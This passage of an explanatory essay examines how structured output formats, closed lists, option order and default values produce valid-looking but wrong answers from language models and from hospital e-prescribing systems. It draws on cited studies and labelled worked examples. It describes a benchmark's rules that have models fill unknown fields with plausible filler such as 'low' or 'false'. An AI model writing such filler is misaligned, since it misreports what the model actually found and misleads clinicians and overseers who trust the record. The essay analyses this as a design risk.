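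Ray also reports that answer accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. That measure counts correct answers inside broken JSON, which a person could have read but a program would have rejected, so a human overseer lost more correct answers than an automated one did.

These models did very badly on most of the problems. On two of the five types they scored below 1% in both conditions, and on the true-or-false questions the enforced answers were right 33% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. If a model can't do a task, a format can only change how it fails. The 88.9% is therefore a poor guide to what a capable model would do, but it does show how enforcement hides incompetence. So does the result for SmolLM2, the only model that became more accurate under enforcement. Its unreadable answers fell by 53 points, and about 37 of those points became silent errors.

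A separate test gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a task it could do, turning 200 requests into calendar entries. When the prompt only asked for JSON, every output was valid and 91.5% were correct. When software enforced the format, every output was still valid, but only 48.0% were correct. For example, the enforced entry for a 30-minute meeting with Leo had the right date, time, person and topic, but a length of 180 minutes. A calendar program would have accepted all 104 wrong entries, 102 of which had a wrong duration and no other error.

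Blocking tokens probably didn't cause this by itself. A model follows the same probabilities with or without enforcement until it picks an illegal token. If all 200 of the unenforced outputs fitted the schema, there was almost nothing to block, and blocking could explain a difference of a couple of points at most. Something else probably changed when Ray switched enforcement on, perhaps the order of the fields or the spacing between them, which a validator ignores but decoding software may dictate. Ray does find that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which serving software ran it. Whatever the cause, turning on enforcement produced the wrong meetings without changing the validity rate.

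### Asking for a format and enforcing it

The worry that formats damage reasoning goes back to 2024, when Tam and colleagues reported that models did worse on reasoning problems if they had to answer in JSON or a similar format. Will Kurt, a defender of constrained decoding, replied that poor prompts and badly made schemas explained the loss. The models in that dispute are now far out of date, but the dispute left open whether models did worse because they were asked for a format or because software enforced it.

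*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separates the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it by running the same prompts with and without enforcement. The tests covered ten models, four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX) and problems in mathematics, science and logic. For the six open-weight models, which anyone can download, requesting a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. There were statistically significant effects in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of those the effect appeared with the request alone.

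Merely asking for a format can make a model worse at mathematics, and shorter answers may be part of the reason. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free-text answers to the same questions. Right answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length changed most, in either direction. A model without a separate reasoning phase does its working in the answer itself, so a shorter answer often means less working.

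Enforcement still matters to an overseer even if it hardly affects accuracy. In the open-weight models, it raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy went from 57.3% to 55.7%. Lee and colleagues gave credit for right answers in broken markup, so these figures don't show how many valid outputs were wrong. If validity and correctness were unrelated, enforcement would have raised correct, valid answers from about 32% to 51% of all outputs, and silent errors (valid but wrong answers) from about 24% to 41%. The real figures could be quite different, but both shares probably rose.

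Recent closed models did much better. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored slightly higher on average when the prompt asked for a format than in free text, though the older GPT-5 nano scored 5.2 points lower. None of these was its company's strongest model, and newer ones have come out since, so the loss from requesting a format may be disappearing from the models most businesses use.

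GPT-5.4 nano handled enforced JSON well, but its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points when software enforced XML. It skipped the calculation and filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Its predecessor scored 86.7% on the same prompt with the same enforcement. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer model to produce structured output in JSON and that the skill did not carry over to XML.

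Studies disagree on whether most of the accuracy loss comes from asking for a format or from enforcing it. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points across three models. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points on Llama-3.1-8B. But *Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models* tested Llama-3.1-8B on three reasoning tasks with four enforcement programs, and accuracy never fell and sometimes rose, by up to about 4 points.

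When tests of the same model give opposite results, the cause must be a difference in the prompts, schemas or enforcement software, not the model's weights. The schema in the favourable test had a field for reasoning before the answer, which could explain much of the disagreement.

The software may also be at fault, because programs that claim to enforce JSON Schema don't all enforce the same thing. *Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models* ran four of them through the standard's official test suite, which covers 45 groups of features. XGrammar let through invalid output in 38 of the groups, and Guidance did so in one. All four also blocked some valid output. When that happens, the model may be unable to write the right answer even though the schema permits it, and the proof by Nguyen and colleagues no longer applies.

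### Room to reason

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) offers a way to reconcile many of these results. Fan gave models the same 100 hard mathematics problems with different format instructions, but did not enforce any format token by token. The simplest schema had only an answer field. Another added one field for reasoning. The longest had nested fields for a restatement of the problem, the known values, an approach, and verified steps.

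| Accuracy (%) | Free text | Answer field only | One reasoning field | Long schema |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 93.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 36.3 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell sharply when the format left no room for working, and recovered fully when that room was added. A single reasoning field did not noticeably reduce any model's accuracy, but the long schema reduced it for three of the four. On easy school mathematics, even the long schema changed accuracy by no more than 4 points for any model.

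Fan argues that formatting and reasoning compete for limited capacity, so a format harms a model only when the task is already difficult for it. The pattern fits this explanation, but the long schema also came with a much longer prompt, which could have lowered scores too. To test this, Fan asked for the same content in ordinary prose. On these problems, Haiku scored 80.7% in prose and 52.5% in JSON, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of its drop in score.

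The two models with the largest losses failed in different ways, and one kind of failure is easier for an overseer to detect. In Fan's main run, Haiku hit the limit on answer length in 49 of 100 cases, and 45 of those answers were wrong. Nearly all its errors were therefore answers that had been cut off, which a program can catch. Quadrupling the limit brought its accuracy back to 84.0%. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points without ever reaching the limit. Its wrong answers were complete, so an overseer would have had no such signal.

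The length limit also helps explain why Haiku lost so much here but nothing in the tests by Lee and colleagues, which used far simpler schemas.

Sonnet scored 93% with the long schema, but only 60% and 63% when Fan repeated that condition later. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service. That is possible, but Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed the same, so whatever changed affected only the long schema. A developer who tested the format only once would have missed the drop.

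Stronger models may lose a little accuracy on problems that are hard enough. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% on competition mathematics in free text and 91.0% in JSON, a net difference of seven problems out of 133, which could be due to chance.

Two other studies fit this account. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found no causal effect of format on GPT-4o's reasoning in 43 of 48 scenarios. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o. *The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo, 2025) found that enforcing a format often made chat-style models worse at generating text, but their classification performance held steady. Choosing a category takes few tokens, so a format has less to disrupt.

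The losses are therefore largest when a task requires reasoning, the model is already near the limit of its ability, and the format leaves no room for the reasoning. All three conditions held in Ray's test, which enforced a schema with only an answer field on tiny models. Chavan's models were also small, at most 4 billion parameters, but they were mostly copying or filling in simple data, and enforcement helped most of them.

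Very large schemas are a separate problem. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to extract data from 35 long or complicated documents. With the schema in the prompt, 107 of 210 outputs were valid. With the companies' own enforced modes, which are supposed to guarantee validity, only 77 were. But 26 of the 30 lost outputs came from a résumé schema that all three companies' services rejected, an error a developer would notice right away.

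Where the services did accept a schema, accuracy fell in some cases and rose in others. GPT-5's accuracy on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, a loss of 22 fields over ten documents, while GPT-5.2's accuracy on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%. Neither mode produced any valid output for a financial-report schema with 369 fields.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

If the model lacks room to reason, letting it reason in free text and imposing the format afterwards could help. Lee and colleagues tested this with two calls, one to answer the question with no mention of a format and another to rewrite that answer in the required format. Compared with doing everything in one call, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and made it worse in 2. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before giving a formatted answer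 improved accuracy in 43 combinations but made it worse in 11.

A single prompt that tells the model to reason first and then write the JSON also works. In Fan's experiments, it raised Haiku's score from 54.3% with the long schema to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% in free text, and GPT-4o mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%, compared with 59.6%. It recovered 80% of the loss from the long schema for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o mini.

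Nguyen and colleagues tested the formatting step separately from the reasoning. Six Qwen models solved a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of several names, and a larger model then extracted the answer from their reasoning, with or without format enforcement. Enforcement raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points. Their proof predicts this result when the reasoning is identical and the format permits the right answer, and both conditions held in this experiment.

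Having a model reason first and format afterwards improves accuracy more than it reduces silent errors. In a small test with four models, Ray found that accuracy was 26.8% with an enforced answer-only schema and 40.7% when the models reasoned first. Almost every output was valid in both conditions, so nearly every wrong answer was a silent error. Silent errors fell from about 72% of answers to 59%, which is still a majority. Reasoning first can't make a weak model competent, and the formatting step produces valid output even when the conclusion is wrong.

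However, two calls take longer than one, and Lee and colleagues estimate that they use roughly twice as many tokens. The difference hardly matters for a hospital that processes a few hundred orders a day, but it could for a service that handles millions of requests.

Reasoning also can't add a missing option to a form. In the allergy example, a model could read the whole transcript, correctly conclude that the doctor never discussed the patient's reactions, and say so in its free text. The form would still accept only "low", "medium" or "high". The model would pick one, and its correct conclusion would be lost unless the developer had kept the free text and someone read it.

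## Wrong picks from closed lists

Wrong picks can happen even when a closed list contains the right answer. Clinicians describe two common slips with drop-down lists. They click the item above or below the one they want, or they type the first few letters of a drug's name and accept the wrong suggestion.

Alshahrani, Marriott and Cox (2020), in *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, interviewed 23 doctors, nurses and pharmacists who prescribed electronically at a large English hospital. Eighteen of them brought up wrong picks from drop-down lists, including drugs for an entirely different condition. They felt this wouldn't happen on paper. One junior doctor said that with handwriting "you know what you're writing". This slightly overstates the safety of paper, since doctors can write the wrong drug by hand too, but writing out a drug's name takes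 a few seconds of attention to it that a click doesn't. Because the study relied on interviews, it shows which errors staff remember but doesn't measure how often they happen.

### How often clinicians picked the wrong item

The Sydney audit in *The safety of electronic prescribing* found 214 errors from wrong menu selections, or 34 per 100 admissions. They made up 43.4% of system-related errors.

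Only 24 of the 493 errors were orders for the wrong drug, although picking a neighbouring drug is the best-known case. At the hospital using MedChart, 106 of the 178 selection errors concerned the strength of a product. One doctor chose 50 mg capsules of the immunosuppressant cyclosporine for a patient whose dose was 75 mg. At the other hospital, which used a Cerner system, selection errors most often resulted in a wrong route of administration. The true number of wrong-drug orders is probably higher, since the audit missed any wrong drug that suited the patient.

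Some of the wrong items had very similar names. A doctor who wanted to inject a steroid into a vein picked methylprednisolone acetate, which must never go into a vein, instead of methylprednisolone sodium succinate. The software warned that there were two versions, but the doctor overrode the warning. Another doctor wanted 1 ml of nystatin drops, an antifungal, by mouth four times a day. The doctor picked the prewritten order for nystatin cream, which was at the top of a long menu, and edited it. The finished order was for 10 ml of cream every four days.

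MedChart required more menu choices than the Cerner system, and Baysari and Raban (2019), in *The safety of computerised prescribing in hospitals*, write that selection errors were four times more likely there. The four is an odds ratio, and it's easy to misread. It compares the odds that a system-related error was a selection error instead of some other kind. MedChart had 38.3 selection errors and 32.2 other system-related errors per 100 admissions, while Cerner had 22.0 and 78.6:

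$$\frac{38.3 / 32.2}{22.0 / 78.6} \approx 4.2$$

The actual rate of selection errors was therefore about 1.7 times as high with MedChart.

Fewer menu choices also didn't mean fewer errors overall. The system-related share of all prescribing errors was about the same with MedChart (42.6%) and Cerner (41.9%), but the Cerner hospital had more system-related errors per 100 admissions (101 against 71). Its doctors more often missed new steps, such as changing a preset time. The Cerner hospital had also made more errors when it used paper, so the comparison can't show which design was safer. It does suggest that removing menus is more likely to change the kinds of errors than to reduce their number.

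Baysari and Raban recommend short lists with the most frequently used items at the top. When a list is too long, they expect busy users to choose the first option on purpose to save time. But they point out that a closed list can prevent serious errors. For example, a menu that offers only suitable doses of a drug prevents users from ordering ten times too much.

### Why a wrong pick looks right

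A misspelt word is usually not a real word, so a pharmacist or a spellchecker can notice it. Changing one letter of "amoxicillin" gives 275 possible spellings (11 letters with 25 alternatives each), and the only real drug name among them is "amoxycillin", an older spelling of the same drug. But when the correct drug is one of 20 on a list, the other 19 are also correctly spelt drug names, and a validator that checks whether the value is on the list will accept any of them.

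We can write the share of orders with a silent error in the drug field as

$$S = w \times v \times p$$

where *w* is the share of orders with a wrong entry, *v* is the share of those wrong entries that are valid drug names, and *p* is the share of the valid ones that are plausible for the patient. A closed list may well lower *w*, but it always raises *v* to 1.

Suppose doctors type 40 wrong names per 1,000 orders. Most are misspellings, and only 2 are names of other drugs. A menu cuts the wrong entries to 10 per 1,000. Suppose also that 4 of the 19 wrong items on the menu are antibiotics a doctor might prescribe for sinusitis, so *p* is 4/19, or 0.21, for both typed and menu orders.

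| Per 1,000 orders (invented) | Typed names | List of 20 drugs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong entries | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong entries that are real drugs | 2 | 10 |
| Wrong entries that are also plausible | 0.4 | 2.1 |

The menu prevents three quarters of the errors but produces five times as many silent ones. To avoid increasing silent errors, it would have to cut wrong entries from 40 to 2.

Compact codes cause the same problem. If a system gives 20 drugs two-digit codes from 00 to 99, a random wrong code has a 19 in 99 chance (about 19%) of belonging to another drug. With 100 drugs, every wrong code belongs to another drug. A notation is dense when nearly every possible string means something, so a mistake rarely produces an invalid string that would reveal it. Numbers are dense too, since changing any digit of a 500 mg dose gives another number.

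Reusing short labels has a similar effect, as *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) found when models had to arrange transport records as nested JSON. The researchers replaced each trip's own identifier with a short label such as t1 or t2, which occurred again under other routes and directions. A Qwen model and a Gemma model then got fewer files exactly right. Many of the added errors were records filed under a trip with the same label on a different route or in the opposite direction. A record in the wrong t1 looks just like a record in the right one. (Sorting the input first removed all of these errors.)

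### One pizza order in six notations

The pizza-ordering study by Ahmed and colleagues tested directly whether the notation changes the number of silent errors. They trained two small models on six notations that carry exactly the same information. In three of them, the order "i want a pie with pepperoni and extra cheese" becomes:

```
tagged fields:  pizza n=1 extra=cheese topp=pepperoni
terse symbols:  p 1 +cheese pepperoni
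plain words:    pizza 1 extra cheese pepperoni
```

The other three are JSON, the dataset's native notation (nested brackets with labels such as PIZZAORDER), and a version of the native notation with one-letter labels. The study took 300 training runs, with different random seeds and different amounts of variety in the training data. People had written the 1,357 test orders. With the most varied training data, the larger model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, gave these results:

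| Notation | Average tokens | Correct | Silent error | Unreadable | Refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Native | 44.3 | 85.8% | 10.3% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| JSON | 44.1 | 81.6% | 14.9% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Native, one-letter labels | 32.3 | 75.2% | 17.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Tagged fields | 22.2 | 85.9% | 11.6% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Terse symbols | 11.3 | 79.7% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Plain words | 10.9 | 87.5% | 4.5% | 4.6% | 3.4% |

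JSON was almost always readable, but 81% of its failures were silent, compared with 36% for plain words. A developer who ranked these notations by how often the output was readable would put JSON first and plain words second to last, even though plain words had less than a third as many silent errors as JSON.

Accuracy could also mislead a developer. Terse symbols produced fewer correct orders than the native notation (79.7% against 85.8%), but also fewer silent errors, because more of the failures were unreadable answers or refusals. If the kitchen makes whatever the model sends, terse symbols therefore lead to fewer wrong pizzas. The gap in silent errors is only 2 points, about as much as results varied between seeds, but it went the same way in all ten combinations of model and training pool.

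Length explains little of this. Terse symbols and plain words take about the same number of tokens, yet plain words did better on accuracy and silent errors. The evidence that shorter labels alone cause silent errors is mixed. Shortening the native notation's labels to single letters raised silent errors from 10.3% to 17.4% on the larger model, but they went from 17.9% to 16.9% on the smaller one.

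Much of the advantage of plain words came from negation. When a customer says "no onions", the model can repeat the phrase in the plain-words notation. In the native notation it has to turn the phrase into a NOT structure, and in the terse one it uses an exclamation mark. If it drops the exclamation mark, the result is a valid order for onions. The larger model made a silent negation error in 2.0% of orders with the native notation and 0.2% with plain words. With the native notation, it also added about one item the customer never mentioned per ten orders, compared with one per 55 orders with plain words.

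Ahmed and colleagues did not use constrained decoding, which in the worst case would turn every unreadable answer into a silent error. The silent error rate would then be 9.1% with plain words, 10.9% with the native notation, 15.0% with terse symbols and 15.2% with JSON. Plain words would still produce the fewest silent errors, but terse symbols would no longer produce fewer than the native notation.

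The refusals came from training the models to reject anything that wasn't purely an order. With every notation, the models rejected at least 95.9% of such requests on average, but they also turned away some real customers. With plain words, the larger model refused 6.1% of orders that contained a greeting, "please" or "thanks", compared with 2.6% of other orders. The generated training orders contained no such courtesies.

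The study's main limitation is that both models have fewer than a billion parameters and were trained on a single task with a small vocabulary. A large general model has seen vast amounts of JSON and may not need help from ordinary words. But size alone doesn't remove silent errors. In *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of AI ordering agents, GPT-OSS 120B always produced valid output, but only 83.0% of its orders were right when the prompt requested JSON and 81.3% when software enforced it. It is unknown whether ordinary words would have helped that model, but they are easy to try inside JSON, by writing `"route": "oral"` instead of `"r": 2`.

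### The order of the options

Language models also have to pick from closed lists, and the order of the items can change what they pick. Most measurements of this effect come from multiple-choice exams, in which researchers reorder the options and check whether the model gives the same answer.

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, asked 41 open-weight models each question once for every rotation of its options (ABCD, then DABC, and so on). They call it a flip when the model's choice changes along with the order. More accurate models flipped far less often, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. Each model's flips were concentrated on questions where its two leading options had similar probabilities, so order seems to work mainly as a tie-breaker. Order therefore has little effect on fields with an obvious answer. It can decide the doubtful ones,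 though, and the finished form won't show which those were.

Flips can also lean towards certain positions. If a question has four options and a share *F* of questions flip, the share of all answers that land on the first position is

$$f_1 = \frac{1-F}{4} + F \times g_1$$

where $g_1$ is the first position's share of the answers to the questions that flip. The first term is a quarter of the stable questions, because a model that sticks to one option will find it in each position once. Suppose 20% of questions flip and the model always takes the first option on those. The first position then gets 0.20 + 0.20 = 40% of all answers. But it also gets 40% if 60% of questions flip and the model takes the first option on half of those occasions. A developer who knows only that the first option is too popular can't tell whether a few answers depend entirely on position or many depend on it slightly.

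A schema normally lists its options in one fixed order, so in ordinary use nobody sees that reordering them can change the model's answer. The model is biased in the same direction on every doubtful case.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured how much accuracy depends on where the right answer is. They placed it first for every question, then second, and so on, and took the difference between the best and worst positions:

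| Gap in accuracy (points) | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Reasoning before answering reduced the gap for most models, and Li and colleagues describe models that reason at length as nearly immune. Examples in the prompt could make the gap much worse. Qwen3-1.7B's gap rose to 56.9 points with five worked examples. The gap also depended on language. GPT-5.2's was 20.8 points in Chinese, even with step-by-step reasoning, so a developer who tests a form only in English may miss a serious problem.

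Other tests of capable models show that the order of the options has small effects. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options on a law school admission test changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of leading models' results, compared with 25% to 30% of small models' results. The changes were about as likely to help as to hurt. *Maya a1* (2026) used short classification tasks, which are closer to filling in a form. Rotating the list of options changed a 31-billion-parameter language model's choice on at most 2.4% of items, while a specialised model built only to choose between options changed its choice on up to 31.7%.

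Some apparent order effects are randomness. Ok and colleagues also tested three OpenAI models on four rotations of the answer options. The choice changed at least once on 3.6% of questions for GPT-6.1 Sol, 11.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 34.2% for GPT-6 Luna. But GPT-6 Luna changed its answer 16.8% of the time when they asked the same question twice in the same order, compared with 21.0% for two different orders. The other two models showed no clear difference between reordering the options and repeating the question unchanged.

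Fields with an ordered scale, such as low, medium and high, may be especially sensitive to the order in which the options are listed. *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (2026) tested models designed to choose an option directly instead of writing text. When the options formed a scale, the models made the same choice under two random orders on only 58% to 78% of items, compared with at least 95.6% for unordered categories. Average accuracy moved by less than a point, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right largely cancelled out. The figures may not apply to general chatbots, but they show that many answers can change while accuracy stays steady.

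Making a model's choices more stable doesn't necessarily make them right. Ok and colleagues combined the probabilities from each option order with those from its reverse, which removed about a third of the flips. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points. These consistent errors are harder for an overseer to catch than wrong answers that change with the order.

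A model's tendency to favor certain answer positions is clearest when it has nothing else to go on. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), models saw the four options of 8,128 Ukrainian legal exam questions, but not the questions themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the last option 42% of the time and the first only 8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro picked the second 59% of the time, and the small Llama 3.1 8B picked the first 92% of the time. The letters themselves seemed to matter little, since replacing A to D with Cyrillic letters or numbers changed accuracy by at most 2.7 points in a test of three models.

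A form can put a model in much the same position if the conversation never mentions the field and the list has no option such as "unknown". With Llama 3.1 8B, someone might eventually notice that nearly every doubtful case had the same value. GPT-5.6's unsupported picks would be harder to spot because it spread them almost evenly. It also chose the right answer 51.5% of the time without seeing the question, compared with 25% for guessing. A capable model can apparently infer a lot from the options alone, so it could fill a field convincingly without any support from the source.

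### Choosing the wrong tool

AI agents choose from a closed list whenever they use a tool, which is a function such as searching the web or sending an email. The developer supplies the list, and the model answers with a tool's name and the values to pass to it. Software may carry out the action immediately, so a wrong choice can have consequences beyond a wrong word in a record.

Enforcing the format does little to improve the model's choice. *Inference for Reasoning Models* tested tool calls with three standard open models. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Calls that were valid but wrong therefore rose from 32.5% to 42.5%. The other two models already produced valid calls every time, and enforcement changed nothing. One of them, Mistral-7B, called a tool in 54% of the cases where no available tool was suitable.

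Models differ in whether they fail visibly or silently. The error breakdown in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) lists a refusal rate of 24.6% and a wrong-tool rate of 8.0% for Gemini-2.0-Thinking, compared with 3.7% and 24.1% for Grok-4, both older models. Gemini-2.0-Thinking would annoy its users more often, but an overseer could see most of its failures. A schema can prevent errors in the type of value passed to a tool, but these were less common.

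Shorter lists seem to help models choose correctly. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 87.1% of the time when it always saw five candidates, and 93.1% when software varied the length of the list, usually making it shorter. The difference was larger on medium-difficulty requests where the right tool was on the list but not at the top (60.9% against 76.8%). But a shorter list can leave out the right tool. On a collection of 3,251 tools, the fixed list of five included it 64.7% of the time and the variable list 61.9%.

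The kind of items added to a list matters as well as the number. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that expanding a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 sometimes made models worse at solving problems. The paper attributes this to tools that are close in meaning but different in function, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions. An overseer who read only the name of the chosen tool would find either choice sensible.

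A model may favour one tool over another even when both do the same job. *BiasBusters* (2025) tested seven models on sets of equivalent tools and found that they favoured certain tools and certain positions in the list. Rewording the prompt changed which tools they favoured but did not remove the bias. Choosing either of two equivalent tools isn't an error, but the same preference could determine which tool a model picks when the tools differ in ways their descriptions don't make clear.

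### Neighbours on the screen and neighbours in meaning

A clinician who slips may pick an unrelated drug, such as amlodipine instead of amoxicillin, while a model's wrong picks tend to fit the context. In the invented menu above, only 4 of the 19 wrong drugs suited a patient with sinusitis, so 10 wrong picks produced about 2 silent errors. If a model's 10 wrong picks were all among those 4 drugs, all 10 would be silent. A model could therefore make far fewer wrong picks than a clinician and still cause more errors that nobody notices.

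The model may also focus on the right item and still choose another. *Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) studied 198 cases in which three small open models chose the wrong tool. In 80% of them, the model gave the most attention (a measure of how strongly it draws on each part of its input) to the correct tool's description. Moving the correct tool to the top of the list fixed only 18% of the failures and broke 5% of the choices that had been right. Artificially increasing the model's attention to the correct tool fixed 91% of the failures. This suggests that these models went wrong when turning what they had read into a choice, though the fix isn't practical in itself because it requires knowing the right answer.

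This makes it doubtful that the usual advice for hospital menus will work for models. Putting common items at the top makes sense for people, who tend to start there, but models differ in which position they favour. On the legal questions, Llama favoured the first option, DeepSeek the second and Claude the last. A developer who arranged a list to suit one model might have to rearrange it for the next. Shorter lists look useful for both people and models, and giving similar items clearly different names and descriptions would probably also help models.

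Items that are next to each other in a menu are sometimes also close in meaning. The two versions of methylprednisolone contain the same steroid, and they share most of their name, so an alphabetical menu lists them side by side. A clinician could pick the wrong one by misclicking, and a model could pick it because the two are so similar, but the order would look the same in both cases.

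## Defaults and fields that must be filled

A default value can put a wrong entry into an order without anyone choosing it, and a required field can make a model produce an entry even when there is nothing to report. In both cases the form is complete, which is one of the main things a simple validator checks.

### Accepting what is already there

*Finding Fault With the Default Alert* (Baysari, 2013) describes a 33-year-old man with epilepsy whose doctors planned to send him home on 500 mg of the seizure drug phenytoin once a day. The hospital's software filled in "three times daily" for phenytoin by default. A junior doctor who did not know the software well missed this and overrode an alert about the high dose, and the outpatient pharmacy filled the prescription. The man took three times the intended amount for two days, until his mother reported that he was having difficulty walking,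 but the harm was temporary.

The doctor had written "once daily" in the discharge note, so anyone who compared the two documents could have found the mistake. The dose was also high enough to set off an alert, but a default that was wrong by a smaller margin might not have triggered one.

Baysari reports that in the Sydney audit, unchanged default times caused 17 errors per 100 admissions with one ordering system and 3 with the other. The size of the problem therefore depends a lot on the software, or on how each hospital set it up.

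Staff at two English hospitals described the same mistake in focus groups for *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support* (Pontefract, Coleman and colleagues, 2018). When a doctor selected a drug, the software proposed a complete order, which doctors sometimes accepted unintentionally. One doctor guessed that 30% to 40% of pharmacists' messages about prescriptions concerned doses that differed from the system's standard dose, though not every such message points to an error. The 27 participants couldn't say for certain why doctors accepted the wrong orders, but they suspected time pressure and poor access to information about patients' medicines.

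The problem was particularly bad on admissions wards, where doctors record what a patient already takes. A simple formula shows why. If a default is wrong for a share *b* of patients, and doctors overlook a share *m* of those cases, then

$$\text{wrong orders caused by the default} = b \times m$$

As an invented example, suppose a default dose is wrong for 5% of patients and doctors overlook one in ten of those cases. That makes 5 wrong orders per 1,000. If doctors typing into an empty box would get 10 per 1,000 wrong, the default halves the errors. But on an admissions ward, where patients arrive on many different long-term doses, the same default might be wrong for 40% of them. If doctors still overlooked one in ten, it would cause 40 wrong orders per 1,000, four times as many as the empty box. A validator can also catch a box that a doctor forgot to fill, but not a default that a doctor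 forgot to change, because the default is a valid value.

Defaults can also make correct values look doubtful. One doctor in the focus groups described reading a pharmacist's query about a prescription from another unit and finding nothing in the notes to show whether a colleague had intended it. The doctor would then assume the prescription was a mistake, perhaps a default that nobody had corrected, and change it.

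The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013), a state agency, analyzed 324 reports of events involving defaults in electronic health records. Wrong times accounted for 200 of them and wrong doses for 71. The most common source was a user's failure to change a default, but sometimes the software filled in a blank or overwrote a value that a user had entered.

Of the 324 reports, 314 (97%) described an error that did no harm, and four described temporary harm. One patient received too much muscle relaxant because somebody accepted the default dose. Another got an extra dose of morphine at a default time too soon after the previous dose. A default stop time cancelled a third patient's antibiotic, and the patient's temperature spiked. In the fourth case, the nurses wrongly assumed that another team was giving an antidiuretic because the default note was to give it "per respiratory therapy".

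The 97% covers only errors that somebody noticed and reported. According to I Advance Senior Care's *EHR default values could lead to medication errors*, the analysts began with 1,249 reports and selected the 487 that contained the word "default". They would have missed a report from a nurse who found a wrong dose without knowing that a default had caused it. They also had no count of all the defaults that staff accepted, so they couldn't calculate an error rate from the 324 reports.

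Text that is filled in automatically can do more damage than a wrong time. MacDonald's *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records* discusses a patient whose doctors' notes from day 5 to day 10 all contained the phrase "moves all extremities", which the software had carried over from an earlier note. On day 9 a nurse wrote that the patient couldn't move his legs. A scan on day 13 found a large pool of blood pressing on his spinal cord, and he left hospital almost completely paralysed below the base of the neck. The phrase was copied text rather than a default, but it created the same problem for readers, who couldn't tell from the sentence whether a doctor had examined the patient that day.

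Hospitals have some fairly simple remedies. Relias Media's *Default values in electronic health records pose patient safety and liability risks* quotes a warning against order sets that open with every drug already ticked. Leaving the boxes empty makes staff consider each drug, but adds clicks. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority suggests checking whether users can easily tell their own entries from the system's. After the phenytoin case, the hospital changed the default to once a day. That protects similar patients, but anyone who needs three doses a day now depends on a doctor remembering to change the default.

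### Fillers in AI outputs

AI developers sometimes write defaults into the instructions. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an Apple benchmark for extracting data from images, gave models rules for required fields whose value they couldn't find. The model should use the schema's default if there is one, and otherwise the first option if the field has a closed list. A missing number becomes 0, a missing yes-or-no value becomes "false", missing text becomes "#", and a missing date becomes 1 January 1970. If a list has a minimum length, the model should add exactly that many fillers.

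Under these rules, an order with no stated dose would list 0 mg, which a pharmacist would question at once. But the allergy-risk field from the earlier example would contain "low" because that option comes first on the list, and a field for whether a patient is pregnant would contain "false". The same prompt includes an instruction never to hallucinate values, so placeholders are evidently meant to be the honest alternative. A reader who knows the convention can recognize "#" as a placeholder, but even that reader can't tell whether "low" is filler or a real assessment.

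Feng and colleagues applied the same rules when they generated the answer key, so a model can get credit for writing the expected filler. They also built 114,000 training examples with largely the same process, and models trained on those examples may well have learned to write filler too. This shows that developers build such rules into AI systems, but it doesn't show how many errors result.

Models can also fill a field with a default that has nothing to do with the task. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a live-video site, without naming a channel. The model, a version of Google's Gemma, called a tool to look up the goals of the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only once, as the default setting of a different tool. When the researchers changed that default to a made-up name, the model stopped choosing "xqc".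 Since xQc is a famous streamer, someone reading the tool call would probably have thought the name was a sensible example.

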